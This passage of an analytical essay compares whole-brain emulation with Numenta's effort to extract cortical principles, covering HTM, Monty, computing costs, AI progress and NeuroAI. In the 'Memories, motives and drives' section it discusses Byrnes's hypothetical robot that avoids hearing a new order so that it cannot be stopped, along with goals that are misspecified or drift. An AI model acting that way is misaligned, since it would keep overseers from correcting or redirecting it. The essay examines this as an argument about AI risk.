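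Researchers need agreed tests for brain simulations because size and detail are easy to mistake for success. When IBM's Dharmendra Modha started a simulation to compete with Blue Brain, Henry Markram sent reporters a letter accusing Modha of fakery. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist who maps connectomes, describes the quarrel in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He thinks Markram also cast doubt on his own project, since anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like.

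When an emulation doesn't behave like the animal, comparing the two doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a badly traced axon, a missing hormone or a process that takes eight hours. The builders also can't expect much benefit from getting most of the details right, because a copy that lacks one essential detail may not behave like the animal at all.

Errors are harder to detect in extracted principles than in an emulation. *The Thousand Brains Project* sets the standard that a system like Monty should be able to do any task the neocortex can do, and that its developers should rethink any mechanism that makes one of those tasks impossible. This is a sensible rule for engineers, but it tests whether a mechanism is useful, not whether the cortex uses it. HTM could detect faults in servers even if the cortex learned sequences in some other way. It could also forecast worse than other methods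 if Numenta had found the right principle but programmed it badly.

Experiments on animals, unlike building the software, can show that a principle is wrong, but the people who extracted the principle decide how to interpret a conflicting result. In the forum thread *Neuroscience verification of HTM theory*, a Numenta employee wrote that HTM was never meant as a complete simulation of neurons. The employee added that the company would change the theory if legitimate evidence contradicted it, but had seen no such evidence published in seven years there. Defenders of a theory that leaves out most of the biology can attribute nearly any conflicting finding to the omitted details. For example, visual cortex responds strongly to a missing image, which HTM does not predict. That response could refute the theory, or it could come from some circuit that Numenta chose to ignore.

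Supporters of extraction also have a fair criticism of emulation. According to the blog post *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010), Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, said that projects such as Blue Brain tend to capture the brain's wiring but not its functions. He wanted a middle way that combined neuroscience with machine learning. A working emulation would also reproduce those functions, but its builders might be no closer to explaining them.

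### What four models keep

The table shows which features of the cortex each model includes. The Blue Brain column describes the detailed models of rat cortex.

| Feature | Zeta 1 | HTM | Monty | Blue Brain-style model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | No, tables of probabilities | Yes, with three states | No, stored points and hypotheses | Yes, with realistic shapes |
| Dendrites | No | Yes, as pattern detectors | No | Yes, in many compartments |
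| Spikes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Layers | Only in the proposed match to cortex | Usually one | No | All six |
| Sparse activity | No | Yes, fixed at about 2% | No | Partly, through tuned firing rates |
| Hierarchy | Yes | Planned, but mostly one region | Possible, largely untested | No, a patch of cortex |
| Movement | Only moving images in training | No, but added in later models | Yes, essential | No |

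No feature in the table is fully present in all three systems that came out of Numenta, though the systems share more general ideas, such as a repeated unit and learning from how input changes over time. This is awkward for a strategy that depends on separating principles from details, because the same group has separated them differently each time. Numenta's researchers could reply that they were learning as they went. Monty's developers also regard some of the omissions as temporary. They expect to add sparse activity, active dendrites and grid cells to the same framework, and may replace Monty's three-dimensional graphs with simulated neurons, which would be more powerful but harder to inspect.

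The Blue Brain column has the most biological detail but lacks hierarchy and movement, which Hawkins has at different times considered essential to intelligence. Even a model that includes every ion channel can have nothing to perceive and no way to act.

### The cost in memory and computing

Hawkins and Blakeslee estimated that a machine as large as the human cortex would need 8 trillion bytes of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for emulating a whole human brain in real time at different levels of detail.

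| Model | Memory (trillions of bytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins's cortex (2004) | 8 | Not estimated |
| Average activity of groups of neurons (level 3) | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons (level 4) | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Neurons in compartments (level 5) | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Small molecules (level 6) | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Positions of protein complexes (level 9) | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |

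Level 4 needs exactly 1,000 times as much memory as Hawkins estimated for the cortex. This is because Sandberg and Bostrom counted 10¹⁵ synapses in the whole brain, about 31 times Hawkins's 32 trillion for the cortex, and gave each synapse eight bytes, 32 times his two bits. Half of those eight bytes record which neuron the synapse connects to, and the other half hold its changing state.

Hawkins's two bits per synapse store only its strength. Software also has to store the connections as addresses, and it takes 34 bits to number each of the cortex's sixteen billion or so neurons. HTM, which Numenta designed later, also needs more than the four values that two bits can represent for each synapse. If permanence changes in steps of 0.01, it takes seven bits to store. At 41 bits per synapse, Hawkins's 32 trillion synapses would fill about 164 trillion bytes, roughly twenty times his estimate.

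His figure also leaves out the time needed to use the memory, because he only wanted to know whether anyone could build one that large. A hard drive that reads 200 million bytes a second would take 11 hours to go through 8 trillion bytes once, whereas a neuron can collect its inputs and fire in about five milliseconds. Sparse activity helps, because a program can skip the synapses of silent cells. But if 2% of the cells were active, each step would still involve 160 billion bytes, which that drive would take 13 minutes to read. A machine that worked at the speed of a brain would need much faster memory and some way to spread the work over many processors.

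Hawkins ran into this limit. In Fierce Biotech's *After working to mimic the brain for 9 years*, he says that Numenta's algorithm works in software but would be too slow at the size of even a mouse's brain. He therefore looked for a different kind of memory hardware. Memory has improved far more slowly than processors. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the recent American supercomputer El Capitan, which has about 42,400 times the processing power but only 540 times the memory.

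Extracting principles has the advantage of producing something useful without building the whole cortex. The standard HTM network has 65,536 cells, each with 128 dendrite segments of up to 40 synapses, or about 336 million synapses if every segment is full. Each synapse needs seven bits for its permanence and 16 for its address, so the full set takes up just under a billion bytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

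Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron would need a cluster close in size to the largest that companies use to train AI. Another group has already used 14,000 graphics processors for a simplified model on the scale of a human brain. The five-compartment version leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so the emulated person could not remember anything new. The estimate also excludes the scan. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up at least 2 × 10²¹ bytes, about 250 million times Hawkins's figure, although the emulation would not need to keep them.

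### Memories, motives and drives

A successful emulation of a person would start with that person's memories, skills, affections and fears, but it might need a body to keep them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one view that a faithful copy would have to include much of the body, because hormones shape temperament and learned movements depend on the size and weight of the limbs. The opposing view is that a simple simulated body would be enough if the copied brain could adapt to it, because people can lose limbs or have organs replaced without becoming someone else.

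A machine built on Numenta's principles would start with none of this. It would have to learn about the world through its own senses, and Hawkins and Blakeslee argue that it would want nothing. They write that people who fear intelligent machines will resent their owners or seize power confuse the neocortical algorithm with the emotional drives of the "old brain". Intelligent machines would have nothing like human emotion "unless we painstakingly design them to". In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there.

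Byrnes agrees that intelligence and goals are separate, but he thinks Hawkins draws the wrong conclusion. Hawkins himself accepts that a useful agent needs goals, saying that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun. So someone has to choose the goals and build a part that evaluates the cortex's plans, as the old brain does when it rejects a route to food because there are tigers on the way.

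The part that supervises the cortex would be hard to write. Byrnes argues that it can't be as intelligent as the cortex, or it would need motives of its own and the problem would start again. But a simple program does not know what a lubricant is. It can learn that lubricant is good only because lubricant leads to a working gear, then an oxygen machine, and then the Mars colony the programmers wanted. The programmers might also specify the wrong goal, for instance by telling a machine that runs a company to care only about the share price. Or the values the machine learns might drift from the original goal. Byrnes's example of this drift is Hawkins, who approves of the neocortex thwarting the old brain and has a section in his book on how it can do so. Byrnes accepts that a trained network could do the judging, but somebody would still have to decide what to train it on.

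Hawkins also thinks it unlikely that a machine would pursue its first instruction and ignore later ones, because nobody would design it that way. Byrnes replies that a machine could behave this way without being designed to. A robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee could predict that a new order to fetch tea would stop it, so its best plan would be to avoid hearing the order. Hawkins also argues that such a machine would need to control enough resources to resist everyone who tried to stop it. That requirement makes a disaster less likely, but it doesn't provide a safe way to choose goals.

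Hawkins seems right about the cortex as a component. Monty, for example, chooses its own movements, but only to identify the object in front of it, an aim its programmers gave it. Hawkins's argument does not extend to machines that act in the world for long periods, which are the ones people worry about.

An emulation would copy a person's motives, so nobody would have to write them. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes writes that with a copied brain "we kinda know what we're getting". The copy should start out as kind and trustworthy as the original, or as cruel or ambitious.

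This advantage depends on how much the builders understand. Byrnes would like an emulation that nobody could interpret, because anyone who tried to alter it would probably break it. If people understood the algorithms, they could give a copy ten times as many cortical neurons, or replace its drives with a desire to raise a share price. But he thinks researchers will need to understand the brain's learning algorithms to emulate it, and that somebody would probably use those algorithms to build a new kind of machine before the first emulation was ready. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also thought emulations, if they ever arrive, will probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

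### What each could borrow from the other

According to the Carboncopies Foundation's article on Numenta, reverse engineering a generic neocortex will not by itself lead to whole brain emulation, but understanding how the neocortex works is a critical step. The algorithm Hawkins is looking for would be much the same in everyone. People would differ in what their cortex had learned and in the rest of their brain, including the drives that Hawkins leaves out.

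Byrnes proposes a way to combine extracting principles with emulation. Researchers would first map a human connectome, which people on both sides want anyway. They would then work out the brain's algorithms and write them as readable code, with named parts such as a prediction error. The scan would supply the enormous tables of learned values specific to the person scanned. If the algorithms depended on something the scan had missed, the researchers would know what to go back and measure. People building an emulation could then use the extracted principles to decide which details matter, instead of recording them all.

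Emulation could help Numenta check its principles. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building one model at the highest possible resolution and then simplifying it until its behaviour changes. One simplification to test is HTM's, which ignores how strong a synapse is once it is connected. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment on mouse cortex which found that a synapse's size reliably indicates its strength, so a scan could supply realistic strengths for a model of that tissue. Researchers could then round them all to "on" or "off" and see whether the model still worked. Bouhadjar's group worked in the other direction, putting spikes and timing back into HTM, but it could only compare its network with the original algorithm, whereas a working emulation could be compared with an animal.

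Schons makes a related argument that emulations can help find evolution's computational solutions, so that engineers can use them elsewhere. Most of what researchers are likely to learn this way in the next few years will come from worms, flies and young fish. These animals have no neocortex, so Numenta would have to wait for a good emulation of at least part of a mouse's brain to test most of its claims.

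## Extracting principles compared with ignoring the brain

People who want to emulate brains and people who want to extract principles from them disagree about how much to copy, but both think engineers should start with the brain. Most AI engineers don't, and by 2026 their systems can do far more than anything Numenta has built. That is strong evidence against some of Hawkins's claims and almost irrelevant to others.

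### The brain as proof and as guide

The simplest argument for studying the brain is that it shows a physical system can learn a language, do physics and cook dinner. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) called for more investment in "NeuroAI", research that joins neuroscience and AI, arguing that neuroscience had long driven progress in AI. The paper's 27 authors include Hawkins and Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who has been one of Hawkins's sharper critics.

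Hawkins needs more than an existence proof, which shows only that something is possible. Like most people who want to build intelligent machines, he is a functionalist: he thinks a mind depends on how its parts are organised, not on what they are made of. On this view, if someone replaced each of your neurons with a tiny machine that did the same job, you would still be you. But functionalism leaves open how many kinds of organisation would produce intelligence, and the neocortex could be one of thousands.

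He therefore also relies on the claim that the brain narrows the search, because biology rules out most of the endless possible learning algorithms. For example, a neuron can only use signals that reach it, so Numenta kept to learning rules that need no information from elsewhere in the network. This restriction is sensible for a theory of the cortex, but it was a drawback for engineering, where biological constraints can exclude the best method. It ruled out backpropagation, which sends errors back through every layer and now trains nearly all leading AI systems.

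The history of AI offers some support for Hawkins. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical switch, and Frank Rosenblatt later built a learning machine from such units. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in the visual cortex respond to simple features over small areas, and that more complex cells build on those responses. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on that pattern, and LeCun developed the idea into the convolutional networks that came to dominate image recognition. Other cases are less clear. For example, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a way of learning from errors in predicted reward independently of the experiments that found dopamine neurons signalling those errors.

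These borrowings are all quite coarse. An engineer could quickly take "look for small features first and combine them" from Hubel and Wiesel and ignore the cortex's six layers. None of the successes required a detailed theory of a cortical circuit, which Numenta has spent twenty years trying to produce.

### Feathers and aerodynamics

Hawkins and Blakeslee knew the standard objection that intelligent machines need not work like brains, just as aircraft do not flap their wings and cars have no legs. They also took seriously the worry that the brain is a kludge, a clumsy patchwork that happens to work. They accepted that parts of it must be kludges, but expected to find something elegant underneath.

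Numenta's main reply to the objection that engineers can ignore the brain uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a book of rules to write convincing answers to questions in Chinese. The answers look intelligent although the person understands nothing, so Jeff Hawkins concludes that matching behaviour is not enough and that engineers have to look inside the brain.

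*Book Review*, a critical post about *On Intelligence* on the forum LessWrong, finds only weak evidence in the book's opening chapters that AI requires an understanding of the brain. The reviewer is fairly sympathetic to brain-inspired AI. Besides the Chinese Room, the book offers the observation that AI systems are unlike brains, the assertion that nobody can understand intelligence without understanding the brain, and the failures of AI up to 2004. Only the failures count as evidence, and the reviewer thought more than half of them were out of date by 2020.

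Hawkins can't use Searle's Chinese Room argument against other people's software and exempt his own, because Searle meant it to apply to every computer program, including one that imitates the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the argument works, HTM and Monty could never understand anything either.

He could have given a better reply. In the comments under the review, one reader recalls hearing that soaring birds convinced the Wright brothers that an aircraft did not need to flap. LeCun has made a similar point in his talks. Engineers who wanted to fly needed aerodynamics, which explains both birds and aircraft. Once they understood it, they could see that feathers and flapping weren't essential. LeCun then asks what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence.

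On this account, the builders of aircraft did extract principles from nature, so the comparison supports Hawkins's general strategy. But it is hard to know which features of the brain are the principles to extract, as aerodynamics was for flight. The Wrights could test one principle at a time, because a wind tunnel can measure a wing's lift without the whole aircraft. Numenta had no equivalent way to test minicolumns or bursting. It could only build the whole algorithm and see how well it performed, so a poor result did not show which part was at fault.

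Engineers may also have no reason to accept the brain's limits. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that digital computers allow a far wider range of mathematical operations than biological networks do. Its example is the gate in an LSTM, which multiplies one signal by another to control how much gets through. The example is somewhat weak, since neuroscientists have substantial evidence that dendrites multiply too, and Numenta later built a gate modelled on them. But the essay's other point, that AI advances at the speed of computer hardware while neuroscience moves slowly, is hard to dispute.

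### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument of this kind. Sutton saw the same sequence repeat over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes it. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs full of chess knowledge, and something similar happened in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed features. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

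Sutton's lesson applies only partly to HTM. HTM has no built-in knowledge of chess or grammar and learns from whatever data it receives, as he recommends. However, it depends on hand-designed encoders for each kind of data, and Numenta never showed that it got much better with a thousand times more data and computing power. Deep networks did improve with scale, which is why companies kept making them bigger.

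Sutton's argument applies much more directly to Monty. He warned against building in simple ways of thinking about space and objects, because the real contents of minds are too complex for them, and Monty consists largely of one such way of thinking. Its developers would answer that reference frames are a general tool for learning and contain no knowledge of any particular object, such as a mug. That answer seems fair for mugs but is less convincing for language, where nobody has shown how to define the frames and where networks with no built-in reference frames already perform well.

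LeCun's criticism was more practical. On Reddit in 2014, he agreed with much of Hawkins's philosophy, including hierarchy and prediction over time, but said that others had held similar ideas for decades. He thought Hawkins and Dileep George had badly underestimated how hard it was to turn such ideas into working systems. He also wanted to know what quantity the algorithm was minimising, and he knew of no serious task on which HTM came close to the best methods. Numenta published an anomaly benchmark the next year, but because the company had written it, the benchmark could only partly address his criticism.

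### The forecast of 2004

Hawkins and Blakeslee predicted that programmers would keep failing to make computers intelligent as long as they ignored how computers differ from brains. They expected simple neural networks to do no better unless their designers first understood what the brain does. They thought AI might produce useful products but not truly intelligent machines. They wrote of the plan to extract intelligence from the neocortex that "no other road will get us there."

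The prologue lists what computers of the time could not do. A supercomputer could not tell a cat from a dog, no computer could master language as well as a three-year-old, and the best robots were "lumbering zombies" next to a six-year-old hopping from rock to rock. Deep networks have been able to tell cats from dogs for more than a decade, and they now write fluent prose in dozens of languages.

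They also do work that the list did not mention. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

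The change in mathematics is just as large. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer program can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

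This partly supports Hawkins's prediction that machines would surpass people in mathematics and physics long before anyone built the walking, talking robots of science fiction. He was right about the order, but he was wrong about which machines would surpass people.

There are limits to what METR's chart shows. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still weaker when a task requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward a model for a correct one. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures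 from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Even if Naam's lower figures are right for office work, they are far beyond what Hawkins thought possible for AI that ignores the brain.

He has two possible defences. One is that the machines are not "truly" intelligent, because intelligence is internal and not a matter of behaviour. No test result could refute that, and it fits poorly with the rest of his theory. In the same book he says that the ability to predict is the crux of intelligence. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, over trillions of examples, so by his own criterion there is a good case that they have some understanding of what they predict.

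The other defence is that engineers stopped ignoring the differences between brains and computers. According to Hawkins, brains teach themselves, tolerate damage and have no central controller, whereas computers follow programs, can fail because of a single error and send everything through one processor. Deep networks are more like brains in these respects, since they learn from examples and usually keep working after losing a large share of their connections.

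They even contain something like the one type of network he praised. In 2004 he thought auto-associative memories came closer to real brains than other neural networks did. Such a memory stores a set of patterns and can retrieve a whole pattern from a part of it. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that a modern version of this memory updates itself by the rule

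new state = Σ (weight of pattern i) × (pattern i)

where the weight of a pattern grows exponentially with its similarity to the current state, and the weights add up to 1. If the current state is a damaged copy of one stored pattern, that pattern gets nearly all the weight and the memory returns it intact. This is almost exactly the attention step in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

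So Hawkins was right that prediction and this kind of memory would matter. But the engineers who built transformers were trying to improve machine translation, not to understand the neocortex. If resemblances this loose are enough to make his forecast correct, the forecast no longer implies that anyone needs to study cortical circuits.

### Learning, data, energy and bodies

A narrower argument for studying the brain remains, which is that deep networks can do a great deal, but wastefully or rigidly, and that the brain shows how to do better.

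Continual learning is the usual first example. A person who spends a month in a new job gets better at it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so the model must reread new facts each time from its instructions, the conversation or saved notes. Training a network further tends to damage what it learned before. This difference from brains is real, but it has limited models less than one might expect, since models with fixed weights can now do tasks that take people more than a day. Companies now distribute language models as copies of one frozen memory, roughly as Hawkins suggested for his intelligent car.

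The brain's advantage looks clearer in data efficiency. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for twenty years hears about 146 million, which is tens of thousands of times less. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model also learned chemistry, tax law and forty programming languages, and because the word count leaves out everything the person saw and touched and everything evolution had already put in place. Numenta's best evidence for data efficiency is Monty, which needed only a few views of each household object, though its task was very narrow.

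The neocortex may not be the reason for this. In an interview with The Transmitter (2024), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador looks to evolution and development for better data efficiency, and to whole animals for how they balance many goals at once. Adam Marblestone used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he gives more credit to the brain's reward functions, the built-in signals that steer what it learns, than to its architecture. He considers it a central puzzle how the genome specifies a reward for something as abstract as earning a friend's respect.

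Reward signals come largely from the old brain, which Hawkins's approach leaves out. If Marblestone is right, Numenta has been copying the wrong part of the brain, and it could extract the cortical algorithm perfectly and still build a machine that learns slowly.

Training a large AI model takes far more energy than a brain uses while growing up, but the trained model can answer some questions with less energy than a person. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, 6,000 times as much as the brain, not counting cooling. But one trained model can serve millions of people, while each person's brain has to develop separately. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request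 to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a question would take a person ten minutes to answer, the computer already uses less energy. Long tasks, in which a model works for hours and writes a lot of text, use much more. Zador recommends spikes as a way to save energy, but Numenta's own models don't use them.

Hawkins's examples of physical skill have held up longest, but they are now partly out of date. In 2024, researchers in Zurich published results from a four-legged robot that learned by trial and error in simulation to climb boxes and jump gaps, much as the six-year-old hops between rocks. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not seen in training, though not reliably. Neither project modelled the cortex. Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test because they thought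 AI most lacked animals' skill in moving through the world, and in 2025 a robot still couldn't match a child at dealing with an unfamiliar drawer of cutlery. Monty doesn't help much with this gap, because it moves only to recognise objects and never picks them up.

LeCun now shares some of Hawkins's dissatisfaction. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world, arguing that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. Like Hawkins, he thinks machines should learn to predict the world by sensing it, but he plans to use deep networks.

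### Cortical properties inside deep networks

Numenta made a similar compromise. Around 2019 it stopped offering HTM as a rival to deep learning and instead tried to build features of the neocortex into ordinary deep networks.

Numenta's researchers began with sparseness. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) connected each unit of a standard network to only a random part of the layer below. They also kept the values of only the k most active units in each layer, set the rest to zero, and reused the boosting rule from the spatial pooler. Everything else, including backpropagation, stayed the same. In tests on handwritten digits and recordings of spoken words, the sparse networks were about as accurate as dense ones on clean data and considerably more accurate on data with added noise, as the mathematics of sparse representations predicts.

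Sparse networks should also need much less computation. A dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs does a million multiplications. If only 10% of the connections exist and only 10% of the inputs are active, only 1% of those multiplications, or 10,000, are needed. But engineers rarely saw anything like a hundredfold gain, because chips are built to process solid blocks of numbers and take extra time to locate the scattered ones that matter.

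Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021) found a way round this in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*. Five small filters that each use only 20% of their positions, with no overlap, can be packed into one solid block and separated again after the multiplication. On a reprogrammable chip, a small network that recognised spoken commands ran up to 100 times faster than its dense version, with a similar saving in energy. This is good engineering, but it is less clear how much the cortex influenced it, because researchers had been pruning unneeded connections since at least 1990, when LeCun and two colleagues published a method called *Optimal Brain Damage*.

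Other engineers have since arrived at sparse activity to save money. The V3 model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion (5.5%) for each token. It is a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network selects which blocks of the model to run. The resemblance to the cortex is loose, since whole blocks switch on together and the selection doesn't involve minicolumns. Still, Hawkins had good reason to think that most of an efficient network would be idle at any moment.

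Active dendrites were a more distinctive idea. Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, wanted one network to learn many tasks without forgetting. They gave each artificial neuron a set of dendritic segments that receive a separate signal, the context c, which says what kind of task the network is doing. The output of a neuron is

output = (w · x + b) × σ(d)

The term w · x + b is the usual weighted sum of the inputs, d is the response of the segment that reacts most strongly to the context, and σ maps d to a value between 0 and 1. If d is strongly negative, the neuron is nearly silent, however strong its input. Only the most active neurons in each layer then keep their values, so different tasks use different groups of neurons, and learning a new task disturbs the old ones less. In HTM, by contrast, an active dendrite only prepares a cell to fire, and learning is local.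 The new network's dendrites were trained by backpropagation, like the rest of the network.

The researchers tested the network with dendrites on 100 tasks in a row. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different way. An ordinary network forgets most of the early tasks. The network with dendrites got about 80% right over all 100, and over 90% when the researchers added an existing method that protects important weights from change. It also did somewhat better than an ordinary network at learning ten simulated robot-arm tasks together.

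The scrambled digits are a favorable test for this design. The context during training was the average image of each task, and at test time the network used the stored average nearest to the input. Images scrambled in different ways have very different averages, so identifying the task is easy. Each neuron also had as many segments as there were tasks, enough for each task to have its own. Monty has similar protection because it stores its models of different objects separately. In ordinary life, tasks blend into each other and their number isn't known in advance. The idea is probably useful where a system can tell its situations apart, but it hasn't become a standard part of large models.

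Numenta's later product resembled the neocortex even less. In 2023 the company launched the commercial version of NuPIC, which runs language models on ordinary processors, chiefly Intel's, so that customers need not buy scarce graphics chips or send their data elsewhere. It draws on Numenta's experience with sparse networks and on careful programming for particular processors. It has no minicolumns, reference frames or voting, and the models it runs are transformers designed by other organisations.

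### What MICrONS delivered

Numenta was a small company, so its trouble turning cortical circuits into better software might only reflect a lack of money and data. The American government tried something similar on a much larger scale. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* explains that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, asked in the mid-2010s whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns. IARPA then set up a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS).

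IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) describes a programme with aims very close to Hawkins's. The plan was to close the gap between human analysts and automatic pattern recognition by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. Researchers would map cortical circuits and use them to design software with brain-like representations, transformations and learning rules. The software was supposed to need only sparse data to reach human-like performance on hard problems such as recognising objects in images.

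Teams at the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, tracing more than 200,000 cells, half a billion synapses and 4 kilometres of axons, according to MICrONS Explorer's *About the MICrONS Project*. They had recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, so biologists can compare a cell's activity with its connections.

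The algorithms were a much smaller result. IARPA reports that the teams delivered pattern-recognition algorithms, informed by neuroscience, that handled noise better in difficult visual scenes. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) describes one way of doing this. The researchers showed natural images to mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex and worked out which pairs of images produced similar activity. They then trained an ordinary convolutional network to classify images, with an extra penalty whenever the similarity between its internal responses to two images differed from the similarity between the mouse cortex's responses. The network was as accurate as before on clean images and clearly better on noisy ones.

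This is decent evidence that the cortex represents images in a way worth copying. But the method used recordings of neural activity rather than the wiring diagram, kept backpropagation, and produced no new learning rule. Robustness to noise was also the main benefit that Ahmad and Scheinkman got from sparseness, so two different attempts to borrow from the cortex had about the same modest benefit. Meanwhile, the gap that IARPA wanted to close between human analysts and image-recognition software narrowed enormously for other reasons, mainly more data and bigger networks.

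A defender of Numenta could say, perhaps rightly, that the programme mapped its cubic millimetre only recently and that theorists have barely begun to use the map. But Matteo Carandini, a neuroscientist whom Mineault quotes, wrote in 2014 that putting every subcellular detail into a large simulation was unlikely to reveal the computations underneath. The same could be said of a map, and Hawkins would probably agree.

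### Help in the other direction

So far, MICrONS has probably gained more from AI than it has contributed to it, since deep networks did much of the tracing. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect this to continue and argue that AI will drive most further progress in mapping the brain. They also think it will help redefine what it means to understand a brain.

The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the two fields, although it needs widening. Citations are a weak measure of influence, because engineers may cite a neuroscience paper for an analogy they thought of afterwards. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) still offers hope that AI could be improved by learning from the brain's great variety of cells.

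David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who signed the 2022 appeal with Hawkins and LeCun, spent most of two decades at Google Brain and Meta's Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. His 2026 interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, traces how the two fields grew apart and where they might meet again. In its introduction, the magazine suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have something to teach AI in the long term. That hope is more patient than that of Hawkins, who expected in 2004 that understanding the cortex would have to come first.

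Some neuroscientists are now applying Sutton's lesson to their own subject. An article listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, for which nine experts gave their views, argues that the way to gain insight into complex neural data is to train large models on vast amounts of it and accept the brain's complexity. If that works, the most accurate account of the neocortex may be a network with billions of weights that predicts what neurons will do but that nobody can summarise, whereas Hawkins wanted a theory simple enough to fit in a small book.
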